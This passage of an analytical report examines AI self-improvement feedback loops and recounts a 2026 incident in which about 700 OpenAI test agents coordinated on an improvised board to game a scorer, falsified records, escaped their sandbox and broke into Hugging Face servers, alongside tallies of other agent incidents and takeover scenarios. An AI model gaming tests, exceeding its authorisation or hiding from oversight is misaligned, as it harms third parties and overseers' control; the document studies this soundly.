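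In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher, explains one reason the equation breaks down. It assumes that every improvement goes back into research at once, but a company has to find an improvement, train a model with it and put the model to work. Ord calls the time these steps take the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

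The fact that $A$ stays finite on every date is less comforting than it sounds, because $A$ can still grow so fast that nobody living through it would care about the difference between finite and infinite growth. Suppose each trip takes six months and the growth factor doubles every time, so that $A$ goes up twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold. After five years, $A$ has risen by a factor of $2^{55}$, or about 36 million billion.

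### Computing and experiments

AI research takes computing as well as thinking, because researchers test ideas by training models. About 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't produce a released model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company that suddenly gained a million agents that could do research would still have the same number of chips.

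Going from a few thousand researchers to a few million multiplies effort by a thousand. Taken literally, the equation with $\lambda = 0.6$ implies that the pace would immediately rise 63-fold ($1{,}000^{0.6} \approx 63$). That is absurd, because most of the new researchers would be waiting for a computer.

To include this limit, we can let effort depend on both research labour $L$ and computing for experiments $E$:

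$$S = L^{a}E^{1-a}$$

Labour's share of the contribution is $a$. If AI multiplies labour in proportion to $A$ while $E$ stays fixed, effort rises only as $A^{a}$, and acceleration requires $a\lambda/\beta$ to exceed one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With $a = 1/3$, $\lambda/\beta$ would have to exceed three. If labour and experiments can't replace each other at all, adding labour alone can't produce acceleration.

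But better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many training runs of a given quality, which loosens the limit. This argument holds if small experiments reveal what large ones would. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and others that they often don't, because software progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. Improvements that help only at large scale require more chips before anyone can use them.

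But they also point out that researchers may have looked for improvements that work at scale because companies kept buying more chips. An automated workforce with a fixed supply of chips might look for other kinds of improvement. The argument about bottlenecks depends mainly on how far labour can replace experiments, and the one attempt they report to estimate this was inconclusive.

Chips aren't the only possible limit. Suppose a model's training has two parts, and AI improves only one of them. If the costs add up, then

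$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If both parts cost the same at first, making $A_2$ infinitely good only doubles $A$. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, since progress speeds up until the neglected part dominates. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law from computing, and Anthropic says it has encountered a textbook case. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, people's ability to review it became the constraint.

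### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside AI companies. That is right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what those companies choose to measure.

Anthropic's main measure is its R&D Automation Index, which uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above by then, and none was at AL5, according to Mint.

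The company built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the levels. Having a model grade its own share of the work is a weakness. It may be too generous, or it may recognise AI involvement more easily in recent records, where more of the work leaves a trace. The jump from 1% to 26% is too big to be all grading error, but I wouldn't treat 26% as a precise figure.

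The bigger problem is that the index measures the share of tasks Claude does, not how much Claude speeds up research. If that share measured working hours and Claude did its 26% instantly, research would go $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks, so the true gain may be larger.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Claude was still leading less than 1% of the research in February, so AI-led work can't explain much of any speed-up before then. AI that assisted people, more staff and more chips could all have contributed.

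Other figures from inside the companies also suggest gains, but they can't be compared on a single scale. Cunningham and colleagues list several from Anthropic. Lines of code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for models from 2025. Staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. Lines of code are the easiest of these measures to count and probably the least informative, since an engineer can merge eight times as many without learning anything new about how to train a model.

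CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two readings of such evidence in its report on a July 2025 workshop. Some observers see full automation on the way, and others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Karpathy's "business as usual" fits the second reading. How much researchers use AI doesn't show which reading is right, because ordinary tools such as compilers are also used throughout AI research. Deciding between the two readings requires an estimate of how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

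### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues made such an estimate in September 2026, which they call very rough. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates without further human labour or computing only if the product exceeds one.

The first is the return to research, which is the same as $\lambda/\beta$. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. The second is how much research effort rises when models get more able, which nobody has measured well. The third is how much a model's ability rises when its software improves, which they put at 6.5 on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Given a return of 1 and this value of 6.5, the second must be at least $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$ for growth to feed itself, so each extra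 point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

They then check this against experience. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start and a fourfold effect by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, then

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% a point. To reach the threshold over that period, the gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. With the gain of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, the result is only 2% to 4%.

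So on these numbers the loop was too weak to sustain itself. The gap between 9% and 15% makes this conclusion look more secure than it is, because the threshold depends on the return to research, and estimates of that return vary a lot. *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese press article by 董 about another paper from the same month, gives central estimates from about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three branches of AI research. If the term has the same meaning in both papers, the threshold changes as follows.

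| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves 2.5-fold a year | 0.8 | 18% |
| Software improves threefold a year (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| Low end of the press figures | 1.2 | 13% |
| High end of the press figures | 1.9 | 8% |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% |

The first and last rows use other estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, and still assume that effort triples. In the last two rows, 9% is enough to meet the threshold. Meeting it would take generous estimates of both the return and the productivity gain, and effort has probably been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold further. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

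The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising. If the productivity gain had risen from twofold to fourfold during the last four of those 16 points, the effect over that stretch would be 17% per point, above their threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be consistent with an average of 9%.

They also distinguish abilities that help with AI research from abilities that matter to everyone else. AI might improve faster at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as speeding up training code, and at its old pace on other tasks. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations is consistent with this. Faster improvement on only some tasks would still be feedback in the full sense, though it might fade if the next improvement needed judgement the models lacked.

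### The case for an explosion

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind those press figures, is the best-known argument that the loop could become strong enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, co-wrote it with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. They argue that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and that better models would then enlarge this workforce again. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of progress into months or less.

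According to 董, the paper estimates that if AI research were fully automated and the returns held up, progress could be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the simple equation, software that starts out improving threefold a year takes about four years to reach ten times that pace, with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\lambda/\beta = 1.5$. Getting there in a year and a half requires larger exponents or an early boost from the added workforce, and the early boost is the part most vulnerable to the shortage of computing.

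The estimate of millions of AI researchers is also somewhat doubtful. 董 reports that a leading company's existing computing could support at least that many top researchers, if each costs about as much to run as today's best models. But research agents also have to run experiments. At the $197,000 per agent per year from Anthropic's April experiment, a million agents would cost $197 billion a year. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work in August. Running a million agents that only think would be much cheaper, but it's unclear what they could achieve by thinking alone.

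Chan and colleagues know these objections, and write in their summary that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek press report, they also accept that those two obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could stop an explosion. Both outcomes are possible. The paper makes a good case for preparing for an explosion, but a weaker one for expecting it soon.

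They also write that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. A system can do that routinely and still fail most of the time. OpenAI's own figures for October show a 35% success rate on tasks of only four to eight hours.

Forecasts about the loop are easy to misread because some concern automation and others acceleration. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029, and the best general forecasters gave 8%. The forecasts' dates explain some of the difference, but someone could hold both views, because an AI that builds its successor at the pace people do would fulfil Clark's forecast without tripling that growth.

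### Money from adoption

Adoption can feed back into AI research through revenue. Customers pay for agents, and companies spend the money on chips and data to produce better models, which attract more customers. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop already visible at individual companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. The loop also directly eases the bottleneck in research by buying computing that automated researchers would otherwise lack. It is slower than the software loop, though, because it requires building data centres, and people can interrupt it. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

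The number of agents therefore matters to takeoff through what people pay for them. A few thousand hobbyists whose agents ran for a minute every half hour contributed very little money. AI companies still get most of their budgets from investors, who are paying for what they expect agents to do later. If a venture capitalist invested after reading about Moltbook, that investment may have added more to the feedback loop than all the agents on the site.

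## Whether disorder can turn into coordination: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Moltbook gave well over a hundred thousand agents a shared channel, but hardly any of them worked together. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant them to work alone. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best evidence so far that agents with a shared channel can coordinate.

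Most of what outsiders know comes from documents published on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report.

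### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to reach a hidden string of characters, called the flag, and submit it. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

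The trouble started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that was missing a file during a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software. Others found such notes and added their own. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using this makeshift message board, and on 27 June a security alert led staff to it again. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July with at least tens of thousands of agents.

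On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas on a new board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the weakness. This was enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Over the next few days, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool this supposed check.

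The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, because some agents reasoned that data stored there might show how the scorer worked. They got out of their isolated environment and, on 10 July, got into Hugging Face accounts. On 11 July they reached the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. By that afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack. The agents eventually ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

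At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, since the agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the first message on the new board and eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems at the time, and staff connected the two cases the next day.

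### What the agents were after

The models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. The investigators could read this text, and they based their claims about what an agent believed or wanted on it. It is better evidence than anything available for Moltbook, where researchers had only the posts, though a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what drives its behaviour.

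Early press accounts described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. The transcripts changed both parts of that story. Wijk and colleagues used a model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60% of the agents and to find solutions or records for about 30%.

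OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, because a record of another attempt might reveal either a solution or a detail of the scoring. The investigators also had no time to check the labels closely, so the 60% figure is rough.

It is clearer that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One called it "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Refusal was rare, though nobody has published a count. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious, and another that kept its stolen access but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI writes that "some agents" walked away, and quotes two.

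The agents still observed some limits while breaking into a company's servers. One suggested emailing the researcher who owned a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it, and they mostly reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it.

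The 90% figure covers only agents that were already on the board, and only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands running ever took part. Agents mostly found the board when they got stuck and started looking for a way round their task. OpenAI calculates that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 that no model had solved. So the figure shows how readily agents that were already trying to cheat joined a larger effort, not how an ordinary agent with a feasible task would have reacted to the same messages.

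### How far they acted together

The board carried about 63,000 messages by 13 July, besides several thousand files, and nearly 25,000 messages named the agent they were meant for.

The agents also divided up the work. On 9 July a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent began assigning jobs. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

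Nobody had given the agents rules for working together, so they made up their own. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the owner of one file went quiet, another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. Two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes, and the second version spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

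The agents seemed hurried and loosely organized, and their rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another complained that its peers were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. One confidently announced a pattern in their machines' restarts, which others soon disproved. One trusted a signature without checking it, which defeated the purpose of having one.

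Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They didn't test this by running the same agents without a board, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a project needs $k$ separate discoveries, and each agent has a chance $p$ of making any particular one. An agent working alone has to make them all, with probability $p^k$. If $n$ agents share everything they find, somebody has to make each discovery, but it can be a different agent every time:

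$$P_{\text{group}} = \left(1 - (1-p)^n\right)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $k = 3$, a lone agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of making all three discoveries. A group of 1,200 agents that share what they find has a 34% chance. If the 1,200 agents worked separately, the chance that any one of them would make all three discoveries is about one in a million, so nearly all of the group's advantage comes from sharing rather than from the number of agents.

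The formula overstates how well the group does, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so their attempts aren't independent, and agents also lose time to false reports. It still shows why a channel can matter so much for a project with several steps, and why Moltbook's channel mattered so little, since an agent gains nothing from a thousand others if none of them posts anything it can use.

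Observers were most surprised that some agents risked their own runs for the group. Certain experiments were likely to ruin an agent's chance of passing, and the coordinator had recruiters look for volunteers near the end of their budgets. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent apparently gave in.

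The volunteers often sacrificed less than it seems, because many had already seen their flag improperly and expected to fail. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 700 others by a tenth of a percentage point each. It gives up 0.01 expected passes, and the others gain 0.7. An agent that valued a peer's success at one seventieth of its own would lose nothing overall by volunteering. This requires some altruism, but not much, and the agents' reasoning often mentioned helping peers when they had nothing to gain themselves.

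### How the investigators worked

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and were able to match 99 to an agent in their collection. The data for the board between 7 and 13 July are therefore close to complete.

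The weak part of the investigation is the reading of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't query. They found that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They also worried that its summaries might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

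About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified while trying out ways to fool the scorer. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler falsifications would have been harder to spot. OpenAI chose the dates studied and could remove confidential material. It gave METR free use of its models but no other compensation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls.

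These limits affect some findings much more than others. The message counts don't depend on Sol's opinion of the agents, and Hugging Face detected the break-in independently. Claims about how sophisticated the teamwork was rely most on an unreliable reader, and there the evidence of disorder deserves as much weight as the evidence of coordination.

### The comparison with Moltbook

| | Moltbook | The July incident |
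|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | None beyond a checklist to read, comment and stop | Nearly all the agents wanted to get past the same scorer |
| Division of labour | Very little, since most comments got no reply | Coordinators, recruiters and agents with specialised jobs |
| Persistence | Short sessions, with little or no memory between them | Runs lasting up to several days, and notes that outlived their authors |
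| Effect on outside systems | Some leaked passwords and keys, but no known joint attack | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other services, and at OpenAI itself |
| Human prompting | Some, but researchers can't tell how much | People set the task, but nobody told the agents to communicate or attack |

The two cases differ on all five points, and the models were different too. OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and to work with other agents. The comparison therefore can't show which difference mattered most.

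In its busiest week, Moltbook had about a hundred times as many active agents as the July board, so the number of agents wasn't the deciding factor in whether they coordinated. Growth in that number is therefore a poor basis for predicting coordination. A common goal, enough time and more capable models are all more plausible explanations, and of these only model capability has a well-measured trend.

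Karpathy's broader claim about unforeseen effects holds up better. Two items on his list, text that spreads from agent to agent and highly correlated activity, appeared in July. OpenAI lists four causes of the incident, one of which is that agents adopted goals from other agents. In one case, an agent had paused because it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued.

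Work also persisted differently than it did on Moltbook. The board kept its contents when agents stopped, so a project could outlast every agent that had worked on it, even if the agents had no lasting memory of their own. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to an internal service.

Unlike the posts on Moltbook, the messages at OpenAI could affect the models themselves. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The research model had also trained while the first board existed, so a network of agents probably helped to shape a later model's habits,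 much as Clark had imagined for Moltbook. The model became readier to use side channels but not better at building AI, so this isn't research feedback.

### Warning shot or unlucky test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, regards the incident as a major warning shot. She compared it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. Relative to that cheating, she wrote, the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her takeover scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, then draw in newer models as the company hands over more of its work. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months.

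This current-slope argument is based on two points, with no agreed unit for the distance between them. The second half of the route could be much harder than the first. Hiding for months from people who are looking is a different problem from fooling an automated scorer for a few days, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool people, which is fair, but it is a claim about what they might have done rather than what they did. Part of the jump also came from the set-up, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and given some very large budgets.

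Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecasts that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that keeps running. The July incident only partly supports this forecast. The agents got into other people's machines, but their activity dropped when a large share of OpenAI's runs ended. A persistent botnet would need models that keep running after their developer stops them, which requires the self-copying abilities discussed in the last section. The forecast concerns later models, so it may still prove right.

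The computer scientist Stuart Russell says loss of control is already happening. Whether he is right depends on how broadly the phrase is defined. For days, OpenAI failed to constrain its agents and didn't know what they were doing. Once staff understood, they stopped the evaluations. People had lost control of one set of agents for a limited time, which is serious, but they could still regain it.

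Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), rejects "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. He has a point, because the word suggests rebellion, and these agents were pursuing a passing grade with extreme persistence. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, likewise told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the damage to a victim doesn't depend on the attacker's motive. Moody doesn't dismiss the danger, and he reports Cotra's findings with evident concern.

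Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls fears of an AI-induced cyber-Armageddon overdone. The known damage supports his view, since the agents took a limited amount of data and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers. Martin and Cotra disagree less than their tones suggest, because he is talking about how bad attacks will be and she about where a trend in behaviour leads. The July incident could be both a modest security breach and a startling change in what agents do together.

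On the same day, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its public post and an outlier in its technical report, which attributed it to a rare confluence of events. The repeated boards are evidence against a fluke. Agents made one in May and two more on 8 July, about five hours apart, and the founder of the second July board didn't know about the first. But the boards weren't independent, because the research model had trained alongside the original board and may have learned to make one during that training.

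It is also hard to generalise from one developer. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes another unsanctioned message board, on a German wiki, where thousands of agents traded answers to a timed test. It came to light in September, but those agents were also OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026). In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects more capable agents everywhere to find ways of communicating and forming improvised groups. He also covers agents at Google DeepMind that cheated on maths problems. DeepMind had built those agents as a swarm, so the case is evidence of cheating at another developer, but not of isolated agents finding one another there.

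The task made cooperation unusually easy. The agents had different programs to attack but faced the same scorer, so one general trick would have helped them all, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. Agents that companies deploy against one another, as rival traders or negotiators, would have much less reason to share. Training added to the incentive by rewarding agents for finishing by unintended means, and the research model rarely gave up. As a result, agents on the July board spent days on a problem that a correct guess about the scorer would have solved at once.

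The reduced safeguards are the strongest reason to doubt that deployed agents would behave the same way. OpenAI had switched off several protections so that the tests would show what its models could do. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A proportional drop would leave about seven of the 700 attackers. The drop probably wouldn't be proportional, because most of the 700 joined after a few agents had shown them a way in, and with too few agents to start it, there might be no attack at all. But at the same reduced rate, a company running a hundred times as many agents would have about as many that might start an attack as OpenAI had in July.

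## Whether human control keeps pace

In July, people regained control of OpenAI's agents by ending their runs and shutting them out of the accounts they had taken. Whether people could do the same with later models depends on what agents can do and how well people can detect, stop and undo it. Both are changing, but the current slope covers only what agents can do.

Let $H$ be the time agents need to do serious, lasting harm, and $D$ the time people need to notice and stop them. People stay in control as long as $D$ is shorter than $H$. In July OpenAI's alarm came 11 days after the first message on the agents' new board, so take $D$ as 11 days and assume, purely for illustration, that $H$ is 30. If $H$ halves every four months, roughly the pace at which time horizons double, and $D$ stays the same, $H$ falls below $D$ after

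$$4 \times \log_2\left(\frac{30}{11}\right) \approx 5.8 \text{ months}$$

If people halve $D$ every four months too, $H$ stays 2.7 times as long as $D$ and agents never overtake them. The capability slope alone therefore doesn't determine whether people lose control. Nobody has measured $H$, so the 5.8-month figure isn't a forecast.

Stopping an agent doesn't always undo what it did. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts cases by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a very low-severity case that nobody could reverse. Without its user's knowledge, an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give the user the place. It later apologised but couldn't restore the stranger's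 position. The July attack was far more severe, but people could interrupt it.

### The incident record

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, faked results, or tried to hide what they had done.

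In August AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, in which models tried social engineering (deceiving people to get something from them). Hindustan Times attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. All 19 came from 10 of 122 runs. Because one run can contain more than one action, the share of runs, about 8%, is more informative than the number of actions. The two models are hard to compare without knowing how many runs each had.

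Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in evaluations where it had mistakenly given models internet access:

- an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on another organisation's system, after its attempts to abort had failed;
- Opus 4.7 downloaded user data and deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target;
- an internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before backing off;
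- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) lists Google among the companies that have reported unexpected or uncontrolled behaviour, but gives no details.

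OpenAI has disclosed more over time, though not by choice at first. On 5 September it acknowledged that it hadn't told the public about its agents' activity on the German wiki, where outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised a framework for reporting such cases. Later that month it released six reports on concerning AI behaviour, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

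The highest figure for a single company comes from a lawsuit that California's Attorney General filed on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The figure is still an allegation, and "losing control" could cover anything from an agent that opened a website without permission to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He doesn't dispute the number in the statements that NPR and the Associated Press quote.

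The largest of these counts covers agents in ordinary use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. The observatory searches X for posts by users whose AI systems deceived them or got round their rules. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and its total for the year had reached 1,664 by late August, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

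| Who counted | Count | What it covers | Known denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 44 | Incidents with agents from several developers, to May | None |
| AISI | 19 | Actions in its own tests | 122 runs |
| Anthropic | 4 | Breaches during its evaluations | None |
| California, alleged | over 80 | OpenAI's agents in testing | None |
| Loss of Control Observatory | 1,664 | Cases that users posted on X in 2026 | None |

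Adding these numbers would be meaningless. They overlap, they use different definitions, and all but one lack a denominator (the number of runs or hours in which something could have gone wrong).

### Why the counts don't show a trend

Of the five, only the observatory has published monthly figures. News reports described its July total as nearly double June's, but June was a quiet month. Hindustan Times reports 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days ending 7 August, compared with a peak of 10.5 a day in March. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the totals are about 339 incidents for the recent period and 315 for March, and chance alone would often produce a gap of 24. The two peaks are therefore roughly equal, even though agents became more capable between them.

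Both surges also came at times of heavy publicity. The first began in February, when OpenClaw was new and people were posting constantly about their agents. The second overlapped with the news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the behaviour, recognises it as significant and posts about it on X. Eastern Eye reports that most of those who did so this year were software developers. A developer who had just read about 700 agents breaking into a company would be more likely to do all three.

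The number of recorded incidents, $C$, is a product of three quantities:

$$C = E \times r \times q$$

$E$ is the number of hours that agents run in total, $r$ is the number of incidents per agent-hour, and $q$ is the share of incidents that people notice and report. Only $r$ measures how agents behave. Suppose recorded incidents triple while the number of running agents grows fivefold:

| | First month | Later month |
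|---|---|---|
| Agents running at any moment | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Agent-hours, at 720 per agent | 7.2 million | 36 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Recorded incidents per million agent-hours | 13.9 | 8.3 |

The recorded rate has fallen by 40%. If users had also become more alert, and reported 10% of incidents instead of 5%, the true rate would have fallen by 70%. But if agents had become better at hiding what they did, so that the reported share fell from 10% to 2%, true incidents would have risen from 1,000 to 15,000 and the true rate would have tripled. All these cases would produce the same recorded counts of 100 and 300.

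A falling rate wouldn't necessarily be reassuring either. It would suggest that agents or safeguards were improving, but the number of people harmed depends on the total.

New disclosure rules raise $q$ directly. When OpenAI promised its framework, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* concluded that "we should expect more meltdowns". On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Without reporting rules, a company would have had little reason to publish a case in which no email was copied.

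General databases have further problems. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July, but it adds entries after the events, so this isn't the number of incidents in those months. The OECD's incident monitor listed news of the observatory's July figures as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Combining the two records would therefore count a report about incidents as another incident. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* attributes the rise in documented cases to wider deployment and better reporting, which is probably right, but nobody has estimated how much each contributes.

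### The outages of November 2026

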